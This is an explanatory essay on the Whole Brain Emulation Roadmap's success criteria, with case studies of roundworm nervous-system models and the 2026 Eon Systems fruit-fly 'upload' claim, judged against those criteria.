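# Levels of success in the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

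## The nine success criteria in the 2008 Roadmap

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "mind uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model and run it. If the model reproduced the brain's workings closely enough, it would behave as that brain would have. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system since 1986, and in March 2026 a company said it had uploaded a fruit fly. Whether either is an emulation, or part of one, depends on what counts as success.

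Discussions of what counts as success in whole brain emulation usually start with *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford known in the field as the Roadmap. It lists nine success criteria, ranging from an inventory of brain parts to a copy that counts as the same person.

### Where the list came from

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, his history of the institute, counts the Roadmap among its early attempts to build a new research field. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, to which the institute invited specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology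 and neurobiology. Sandberg and Bostrom combined a paper that had gone round beforehand with the participants' additions. (Carboncopies, a foundation whose working group is now updating the Roadmap, describes the two as editors of a compilation.)

The workshop deliberately left out theory of mind, personal identity and ethics. Sandberg and Bostrom thought these subjects important, but expected discussions of them to go better once people understood the brain better. The omission is slightly awkward because the last two success criteria are about consciousness and personal identity.

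In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the Roadmap, said that those involved pretty much agreed it was not a roadmap, because it contained no worked-out plan by which emulation would be possible and feasible. He thought it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data and neglected what engineers call system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene's complaint is mostly about the missing plan, but he added that system identification immediately raises the question of what a satisfactory emulation would be.

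### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run as if it were another. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for something that mimics the outward results of a system, and "emulation" for something that mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

A footnote makes this more exact. Take a system S with a state x(t), meaning everything about it at time t that bears on what it does next. For a brain that might include voltages and the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. A rule f turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

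x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model T has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if it starts from nearly the same state, X(0) = x(0) + ε₂, where ε₂ is small, and gives the same output, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs. (The footnote's formula applies the tolerance to the states, |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, although the sentence around it is about outputs.) T emulates S if, in addition, F = f up to a bijective transformation of the states, meaning that the model follows the same internal rule as the original once its states are relabelled one for one.

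Traffic lights are a simple example. The original controller has three states, 0, 1 and 2. Each minute its rule f advances the state by one, returning from 2 to 0, while g maps the states to red, green and amber. A second controller that cycles through states A, B and C in the same order is an emulation, because only the labels differ. A third controller, made from a clock and a printed timetable giving the colour for every minute of the year, produces the same outputs. But it has over half a million internal states where the original has three, so no relabelling will turn one rule into the other. The clock only counts minutes, and G, the timetable, determines the colours. This difference starts to matter if the original gains a pedestrian button, because the timetable will be right only for the presses its author foresaw.

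*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model may copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that there is none.

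Sandberg and Bostrom also put the contrast more loosely in their main text, saying that an emulation has all the relevant properties of the original and a simulation has only some. They acknowledge that the crucial issue is then which properties are relevant. Someone emulating an old computer copies the bits in its memory and how the processor handles them, and can ignore the currents inside the chips. Nobody yet knows where the corresponding line falls in a brain, or whether there is one.

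Chaos is a problem for the strict definition. In a chaotic system small differences grow, typically exponentially, so two copies that start almost alike end up behaving quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, which makes it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics too. Any scan leaves some starting error ε₂, which will eventually grow until the model is outside the tolerance. By the strict definition, the model then no longer even simulates the brain. Better scanning delays this surprisingly little. If the error doubles every tenth of a second (an invented figure), a scan a thousand times more accurate allows ten more doublings, or about one extra second.

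The solution the Roadmap suggests starts from the noise in real brains. Synapses are unreliable and molecules move at random, yet meaningful brain states still develop. A brain put back into exactly the same state twice would presumably not do exactly the same thing both times, and it seems odd to ask more of a model than of the original. The Roadmap therefore proposes a softer kind of emulation, in which the model's error stays below the brain's own noise. The model's course would then be practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken.

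This looks achievable for the numerical precision of a model. Storing a quantity in M bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or roughly six decibels per bit. Recordings of the electric field in brain tissue show fluctuations of some millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of perhaps a hundred to one. Seven bits would cover that, so rounding error is probably not the obstacle. Errors in the measured parameters are harder to dismiss. Random noise tends to average out over time, but a synapse that the model makes slightly too strong stays too strong, and many small biases of that sort could add up. Sandberg and Bostrom say only that a softer definition "may be possible" and give no formula for it.

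### The nine levels

Sandberg and Bostrom's criteria for a running model concern what kinds of activity it produces and whose activity it most resembles. One can check both under the softer definition, even though one can't check an emulation by running it beside the original brain and comparing the two moment by moment.

| Level | Name | What the project must achieve | Properties required | Example |
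|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of every object at a chosen size scale, with its properties and interactions | Fine structure, chemistry and dynamics, accurate to the chosen resolution | A catalogue of a mouse brain's neurons and synapses and how they respond to signals |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of an entire brain | Enough resolution and information to get from structure to function | A stack of microscope images covering the whole mouse brain |
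| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined into a single map of the brain's low-level objects | One object in the model for each object in the scan | Pick any synapse in the images and find its entry, with its settings, in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species | Small-scale causal dynamics that are right in general | The model mouse brain goes into slow-wave sleep and wakes up again |
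| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Long-term dynamics and adaptation, fitting responses, full capacity to learn | The model mouse forages, hides and learns a maze as mice do |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of the scanned brain than that of any other brain | Correct internal and outward responses; most of the original's memories and skills | An owner recognises her own dog in the emulation |
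| 6a | Social role-fit emulation, or person emulation | The ability to fill a social role and win acceptance in it | Depends on the role; at the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart | An emulated bookkeeper does the whole job and keeps her clients |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had | Real consciousness, as in a normal human being | An emulated patient who complains of toothache actually feels pain |
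| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A continuation of the original mind, either as the same person or as a surviving continuer | The original has reason to care about the emulation's future as her own | Someone about to enter the scanner can rationally look forward to waking up as the emulation |

The first few rows can be matched to the equations for a simulated system. A complete scan records the brain at one moment, so it corresponds to the starting state x(0). The parts list describes how the components behave and interact, which the rule f requires. The brain database combines the two. No one runs the model until level 3, so Sandberg and Bostrom write that levels 1a, 1b and 2 are not, properly speaking, successful emulations. They still call them important milestones that would be useful in themselves, and they expect a full parts list to do for brain research what genomics did for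 cell biology.

A scan corresponds only roughly to x(0). The scanning methods the Roadmap favours cut up a preserved brain, so they capture its structure but not its activity. Anything held only as a pattern of firing, such as the contents of working memory, would be lost. Sandberg and Bostrom think the likely result is amnesia for the time just before the scan. They don't consider this a decisive problem, because people have remained themselves after comas and after near-drowning in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

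The report is mainly about how to achieve levels 1 to 5, of which only 3, 4 and 5 are emulations proper. The criteria for levels 3 and 4 require activity such as sleep or foraging to be "emergent", meaning that it arises from the interaction of the parts without anyone having programmed it in. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that this requires rather little understanding of the brain as a whole. For instance, if rhythmic firing across many neurons turns out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons and their connections will produce the rhythm whether or not its builders know what it is for.

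Moving from level 3 to level 4 adds time and learning. New neurons appear in some regions of the adult brain over weeks, so Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation meant to run faithfully for only a few days could probably ignore them. They think the remodelling of existing branches and synapses, which takes hours to months, is likely to be important for learning. A model with fixed wiring might well reproduce sleep and waking but still fall short of level 4. Level 5 compares the emulation with a single brain rather than with the species, which requires different evidence. The hierarchy leaves out emulations of parts of a brain, such as a retina, although the report treats them as milestones too.

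Sandberg and Bostrom include levels 6a, 6b and 6c in the table "for completeness", because of the philosophical interest in the subject. They describe these levels as poorly understood and hard to operationalise, or turn into something testable. They also say they do not know how the three relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. The letters therefore do not rank the three levels, and the number 6 does not mean that they follow from level 5.

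The report then leaves all three unexamined, citing the complexities of consciousness. That is a good reason to skip 6b but a weak reason to skip 6a, since whether an emulation can hold a job is largely a social and economic matter. Elsewhere, the report more usefully separates 6a from 6b. According to the report, the criteria up to and including 6a seem to need no strong metaphysical assumptions, whereas 6b assumes multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems. Muehlhauser relied on the same boundary when he asked Koene to take "whole brain emulation" to mean 6a, to keep consciousness and identity out of the conversation.

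### The argument from a perfect copy

Sandberg and Bostrom offer one argument that links the lower levels to the higher ones. If the mind supervenes on the physical, meaning that two things with the same physical properties must also have the same mental ones, then achieving level 3 in enough detail should also achieve some or all of the other levels. A simulation of every particle in a brain, including quantum mechanics, would plausibly be enough even if consciousness depends on quantum effects, though they see no evidence that it does. An atom-for-atom material copy of the brain appears to meet every criterion except possibly 6c, because a perfect copy of a person could still be someone else.

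The case for the material copy is stronger, because a duplicate brain has all the physical properties of the original and supervenience therefore applies to it directly. A computer running a particle simulation shares a mathematical structure with the brain, but its chips have quite different physical properties. Concluding that it has a mind also requires multiple realizability, which someone could consistently reject while accepting supervenience. *Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on brain-like hardware, notes that philosophers often appeal to the difference between simulating and duplicating a thing but have rarely explained it. The Roadmap also treats the difference briefly, calling the material copy "a somewhat inflexible and very particular kind of emulating computer".

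Even if the argument works, it shows only that some level of detail would suffice, not that simulating the brain at that level would be feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the random behaviour of every molecule in a human brain in real time would take about 10⁴³ calculations per second, compared with 10¹⁸ for a model of neurons that fire and connect. The leading supercomputer of 2008 managed somewhat under 2 × 10¹⁵. Sandberg and Bostrom think the particle level is probably far more detailed than necessary. The practical hope for emulation rests on scale separation, the possibility that larger processes in the brain don't depend on the fine detail beneath them.

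### Other scales with similar names

The Roadmap also has an eleven-level scale for how finely a model represents the brain, from whole computational modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Readers often confuse this scale, titled "Levels of emulation", with the success criteria, which appear under the heading "Levels of emulation and success criteria". The report's opinion that emulation needs "at least level 4 to capture the specificity of individual brains" refers to detail level 4, a network of spiking neurons. On the success scale, level 4 is the species-generic emulation, and individuality first appears at level 5. Because the detail scale doesn't measure what a model achieves, a very detailed model can still fail at success level 3.

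"Person emulation" is also ambiguous. Early in the Roadmap it means a conscious emulation of one particular mind, but in the table of criteria it is another name for 6a, which does not require consciousness.

More recently, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes replacing a pass mark with a degree of "fidelity", scored on a large battery of tests of network activity, memory, language, motor skill and so on. The emulation can be compared with either the original individual or a stereotyped brain, which roughly matches the difference between levels 5 and 4. A faithful copy need not score high, because if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) makes the criteria depend on the emulation's purpose and on one's assumptions about the philosophy of mind.

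Zanichelli and colleagues instead define a "minimal brain emulation" by what the model must contain, grading features such as the accuracy of its connections, its cell types and its capacity to rewire itself. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons. Passing this threshold makes a model a candidate for emulation but does not show how accurate it is. They leave aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, much as the 2007 workshop did, and list the lack of standardised evaluation criteria among the field's main remaining problems.

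## The roundworm: a complete wiring diagram without an emulation

A wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* for decades without emulating its nervous system. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986 after fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed electron micrographs. Their connectome, or map of neurons and synapses, contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

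Zanichelli and colleagues note that the map combined data from five animals, including a larva and a male. Strictly speaking, it fell short even of success level 1b, the complete scan of one brain. Biologists have since reached that level with about ten connectomes, each from a single worm. These show that two hermaphrodites of the same age can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, which would matter for level 5.

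### The missing half of the inventory

A brain database (level 2) needs a parts list as well as a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom call this milestone the "complete inventory" and use the worm as their example. The inventory would include the electrophysiology of the worm's cells and synapses, meaning how each cell's voltage responds to incoming current and how strongly and quickly each synapse acts. They thought a full emulation would be possible with this inventory and all the rules by which the parts change from moment to moment. In 2008 biologists lacked the electrophysiology, probably because the worm's neurons are so small.

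Researchers still lack most of the data they need to emulate the roundworm's nervous system. They can record directly from only one or a few neurons at a time, and must immobilise the worm and cut through its outer layer to do so. Imaging with fluorescent calcium indicators, which light up when a neuron is active, covers far more cells. One group followed about 150 head neurons at once, roughly half the nervous system, but at under two frames a second. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can drift between neurons without a synapse, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes them.

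Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much these omissions matter. In 113 worms, they used light to switch on single neurons, one every 30 seconds, and recorded how the other head neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible in the head. They then built a model from the connectome, as someone attempting an emulation might. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring data and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing.

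Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more. But over all pairs, R² was below zero, which means that the predictions were less accurate than giving every pair the average response.

Wrong connection strengths explained part of the mismatch. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram, agreement improved but stayed poor. They then measured mutant worms with a defect in releasing neuropeptides and some other transmitters outside synapses. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' activity somewhat better than that of normal worms, though still badly. This suggests that some signals in a normal worm take routes that no wiring diagram shows. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it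 also releases a peptide. Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment, since the worms were immobilised and less active than normal, and some from the model's simplifications. I doubt that fixing either would make the wiring diagram a sufficient basis for a model.

### Worms with simulated bodies

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that there did not appear to be any obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. They were right that an attempt was possible. OpenWorm, an open-science project, began one in 2011, and its simulated worm can crawl. The project builds up from ion channels (the pores that let current through a cell's membrane) to a moving body. Researchers have recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the modellers take many values from related channels in other species.

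BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes further. It has 136 neurons, each divided into tiny compartments. Its simulated body has 96 muscles, senses its simulated surroundings and feeds the result back to the neurons. The worm zigzags much as a real one does when following a chemical. Zhao and colleagues checked five of the neurons against direct recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They optimised the properties of the synapses to reproduce recorded activity.

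BAAIWorm probably does not reach level 3, the functional brain emulation, which requires a substantial range of the species' basic activity. A real worm roams, dwells, sleeps while it moults and learns which smells go with food, whereas BAAIWorm has one way of moving. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime" and not as a digital twin of the whole nervous system. The activity is also supposed to emerge from the parts, but the modellers tuned some of the parts to produce it. The closest match among the Roadmap's milestones is the "organism simulation", built from general data about a species. Sandberg and Bostrom say this would not be a true emulation.

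The Roadmap's optimism about invertebrates rested on anatomy and computing. It said a modest cluster of computers could already simulate the brain of a snail or a fruit fly, and it was probably right about that too. A worm model now runs on consumer hardware, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why there is no emulated worm.

### Scale separation

A model built from a complete inventory of the worm's cells and synapses would work only if the molecules inside those synapses could safely be left out. This assumption, called scale separation, tends to hold when the larger processes and the finer ones beneath them differ in size, energy or speed by orders of magnitude.

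Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which vast numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. A physicist can accurately simulate how the laser's patterns of light grow and decay without following the atoms. Similarly, a computer's logic operations don't depend on the details of the currents that carry them. A turbulent fluid, by contrast, has no gap between its large and small scales, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without also simulating the small-scale flow.

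It is unclear which of these a brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. This is a reason to model individual neurons, but it doesn't show whether the individual molecules within them matter. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model might be able to replace the chemistry of each synapse with a simple rule, or to track the concentrations of molecules rather than each molecule.

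Emulation would be infeasible without a cut-off, a scale below which details can be left out. An emulation needs a rule that determines the model's next state from its present one. If omitted details kept affecting the larger scale, two brains represented by the same state in the model could go on to do different things, and no rule at that scale would be correct for both, however good the scan. A model might still reproduce particular phenomena, but not the causal structure of the whole brain.

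The Roadmap states the assumption in two ways. In the section on scale separation, meeting criteria 1a (a parts list) and 1b (a scan) at the right resolution "enables the higher criteria to be met". The list of assumptions a few pages later makes a weaker assumption, that meeting criterion 2 (a finished database) is enough for "one or more" of the higher criteria. Getting from the parts list and scan to the database requires working out which values each synapse in the images should have in the model. The first version skips this step, which is where work on the worm has stalled.

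For the same reason, the worm is not yet evidence against scale separation. Nobody has completed level 2 for it, so the failure to reach level 3 may be due only to missing measurements. Even the neuropeptides do not obviously require a finer scale, because a model could represent them as concentrations if those had been measured.

### How much detail, and how much computing

The Roadmap's scale of modelling detail, which John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop, has eleven levels. The estimates in the last column are for running a human brain in real time.

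| Detail level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
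| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins are assembled | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they sit in the cell | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
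| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that whole brain emulation would need detail level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, so the group was small. The group also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. A scan at that resolution captures shape, but levels 5 and 6 also need the types of ion channel and the concentrations of chemicals. Electron microscopy, the only method in 2008 that could resolve synapses, shows little of either.

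A spiking network at level 4 describes the worm poorly, because most of its neurons seem to communicate by graded changes in voltage instead of spikes. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Koene called this form of signalling one of the animal's "oddities". Another, he said, is that each neuron does a rather sophisticated job of its own, so that, compared with a human brain, the worm has something more like 302 brain regions. He thought the fruit fly was a better small-scale test.

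For a human brain at level 5, the estimate starts by dividing the neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each small enough to treat as having a single voltage. Updating a compartment takes about 10³ operations, and the model updates 10⁴ times a second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that a $1 million machine would reach this speed in 2033 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, or in 2068 if they followed the slower trend for commodity computers. The earlier date looks like a mistake. In an appendix, they put supercomputing in 2008 at about 10 million operations per second per dollar, growing tenfold every 3.7 years. At that rate, a $1 million machine would start at 10¹³ operations per second and need nine tenfold increases, which would take about 33 years, until 2041. The 2033 date fits a machine that starts at 10¹⁵, but the supercomputer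 that ran at that speed in 2008 cost around $100 million.

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because computing speed is no longer the main concern. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains are memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors. They estimate that a mouse brain built from simple neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor from 2025 can calculate that fast, but holds less than 0.3 terabytes. They consider the shortage of data a more fundamental problem than either bottleneck, especially the shortage of recordings and wiring diagrams from the same animal. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to their report, still estimated that human emulation was a few decades away.

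### Inferring function from structure

The shortage of data relates to Koene's complaint that the Roadmap neglects system identification. He suggested to Muehlhauser that researchers draw a box around a small piece of brain, decide which of its input and output signals matter, and find the function that turns the inputs into the outputs. He cited Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, as proof of principle. On this view, scans need to be combined with extensive recording from living brains.

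The complaint is too strong as a description of the Roadmap. One of the milestones is to demonstrate that all the relevant functional properties at some level of detail can be deduced from a scan. Sandberg and Bostrom also list this among their main uncertainties and propose testing it by scanning a system whose workings are already known and checking whether they can be deduced from the images. But they give the milestone a single sentence and no method, and they name computing power and funding for scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large-scale simulations. Koene was right about the emphasis, and the roundworm is evidence for his view.

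In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called inferring function from structure "an unsolved challenge". *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 report, gives two reasons. A wiring diagram without molecular information leaves out much of what determines how a neuron fires. And hardly anyone has measured both the structure and the behaviour of the same synapses on a large scale, so there is little data from which to learn how one predicts the other. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, adds that people who run models on wiring diagrams have to get the sign and strength of each connection from elsewhere, usually from rough assumptions.

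Recording alone won't solve the problem either, which complicates Koene's remedy. Kording and colleagues point out that many different settings of a circuit can produce the same activity, and more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, with no wiring diagram, and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be only a simulation in the Roadmap's sense, because its internal workings need not match the worm's.

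Kording and colleagues propose using machine learning to predict function from structure. Experimenters would stimulate pieces of living tissue, record the responses, and then image the same tissue with its molecules labelled. A system trained on enough of these pairs would estimate a synapse's properties from its image, and how uncertain those estimates are. They suggest testing this first in the retina and also in the worm, to find out whether molecular labels improve predictions beyond what the known connectome gives. This is close to the test proposed in 2008, and the data for it do not yet exist.

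### The remaining assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom list several further assumptions that feasibility depends on, but they don't say which success levels need them. One can mostly work this out from the definitions.

Component tractability is the assumption that researchers can understand the parts at the lowest modelled level well enough to simulate them accurately. It is first needed at level 1a, because a parts list has to include how the parts interact, and everything built on the list also depends on it.

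Computability is the assumption that a computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or that anything it can't calculate has no relevant effect on behaviour. It matters only from level 3 upwards, where the model runs. The second alternative is enough for levels 3 to 5 and for 6a, the ability to fill a social role. It may not be enough for 6b, since something uncomputable could conceivably affect experience without affecting behaviour. Koene told Muehlhauser that he worried less about computability than about precision. Nobody can copy anything with infinite precision, but digital audio is good enough to listen to, and he saw signs that the brain does a lot to keep its own signals reliable.

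A model must also run on a machine that someone could build, a requirement called simulation tractability. Levels 3 to 5 do not specify a speed, so a slow emulation could meet them. The requirement is more demanding at level 6a, where the emulation must be able to fill a role such as a job, because most jobs require a certain speed.

Brain-centredness is the assumption that accurate behaviour requires simulating the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it. The assumption hardly matters at level 3, because a brain model can show sleeping and waking states with a very crude body. It starts to matter at level 4, where the model has to behave like its species, and matters more at level 5, which requires most of the individual's skills. The spinal cord holds some learned control of movement, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend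 subjective months learning to use its body again. Koene thought it odd to list brain-centredness as an assumption, since the engineer chooses where to draw the boundary. That choice is fairly easy for the worm, because only 188 of its 302 neurons are in the head, and a model of the head alone would leave out more than a third of the nervous system.

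## The fruit fly of 2026: functional, species-generic or individual?

Koene thought the fruit fly would make a better small-scale test than the worm, and since October 2024 biologists have had a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain. The diagram, called FlyWire, comes from a single female and contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images. People then spent 33 person-years correcting the tracing, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) recounts in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

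### A brain model with one adjustable number

In the same month Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the diagram into a running model. All its neurons follow one simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming spikes push a neuron's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. For neuron i, with voltage v and synaptic input g:

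dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T,  dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, gᵢ rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse from j to i, or falls by that amount if j is inhibitory. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 value and took the other constants from earlier work. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

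Shiu and colleagues tested the model on two reflexes, feeding and antennal grooming. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, or mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire every time. When they shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's actual wiring. In the model, a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e suppressed MN9, although biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. Experiments on living flies then showed that activating them does inhibit feeding.

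The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea plays no part in extending the proboscis. Usnea seems to depend on neuropeptides, which this model, like the worm models, omits. The model's predictions were also poor for some inhibitory neurons, because all its neurons are silent until stimulated and an inhibitory neuron activated alone has nothing to inhibit.

### The upload announcement

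On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the company had connected the 2024 brain model to a simulated body. He said the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, is now at Eon. A video posted shortly before by one of the company's founders shows the fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, then walking on and eating.

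Eon Systems explained the details two days later in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system runs in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from there.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and oDN1 controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding.
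4. Controllers in the body model convert these signals into movements of its 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours.

Most of the output neurons in step 3 are descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a living fly, circuits in the cord help turn these neurons' signals into leg movements. FlyWire doesn't include the cord, so Eon used controllers trained to walk by imitating real flies. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means that the brain model steers the body while the controllers produce the leg movements.

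The fly's vision matters even less. It comes from a separate model of the visual system, whose output Eon calls "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influences the fly's behaviour. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, this model supplies the glowing neural activity in the video.

### What the 91 per cent counted

Andregg did not explain the 91 per cent figure, but it matches one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, before the model had a body. They tested 164 of the model's predictions against experiments, and 91 per cent agreed. The predictions were about the feeding and grooming circuits, for example whether a certain neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it stops a fly from extending its proboscis, and none was about a simulated fly finding its way to food.

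Most of the 164 predictions were tested in a single experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92, or 87 per cent. Without this experiment, the model's accuracy falls to 84 per cent. That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the predictions cover neurons in only two circuits. Eon's technical post gives no comparable figure for the embodied fly.

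### Where the walking comes from

The Carboncopies Foundation replied to the announcement in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It mainly objects that the body model supplies the walking and grooming movements, while the brain model only switches them on. This body model can turn noisy or badly timed signals into convincing steps, so the video can't show whether the brain model is any good. The foundation suggests that even a random number generator could produce behavior that looks like a fly's. It adds that the virtual world may offer only one sensible thing to do at each moment. For Carboncopies, an emulation succeeds if its internal dynamics match those of the living brain, however well it performs a task.

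Eon's own account supports the point about walking. The point about the random generator is more doubtful. Random signals might well make the fly walk, but they would be unlikely to make it head for the food and stop to groom just when dust had built up. An easy test would be to connect the same body to a brain model with shuffled weights, which Shiu and colleagues tested without a body. Eon's post includes no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the performance depends on the connectome.

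Two days after its announcement, Eon gave a much more modest account that lists many of the model's limitations. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and has only a small subset of a fly's senses. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and Eon uses a handful. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each stimulus should drive the sensory neurons and how sharply a given signal should turn the body. They warn against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole repertoire.

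### Grading the fly

By the Roadmap's criteria, the fly reaches level 2, the brain database, at best. The scanned neurons have counterparts in the model, although it merges all the synapses between two neurons into one connection. But the model gives every neuron the same threshold and every synapse the same strength, apart from its sign, and nobody measured these values in the scanned fly. The Roadmap lets a project choose its resolution, so one could call this a finished database of neurons and signed synapse counts. The model's mistakes about Usnea and the inhibitory neurons, however, suggest that this resolution is too coarse to support the higher levels.

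The case for level 3, the functional brain emulation, is stronger than the criticism of the video might suggest. The feeding and grooming responses emerge from the wiring, and Shiu and colleagues' model involved far less tuning than BAAIWorm. Still, two reflexes are not a "substantial range" of a fly's basic activity. The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, so it has no state resembling sleep or waking. Walking doesn't count, because the controllers produce it. The feeding circuit is closer to the Roadmap's milestone of a partial emulation, though it makes too many errors to reach even that.

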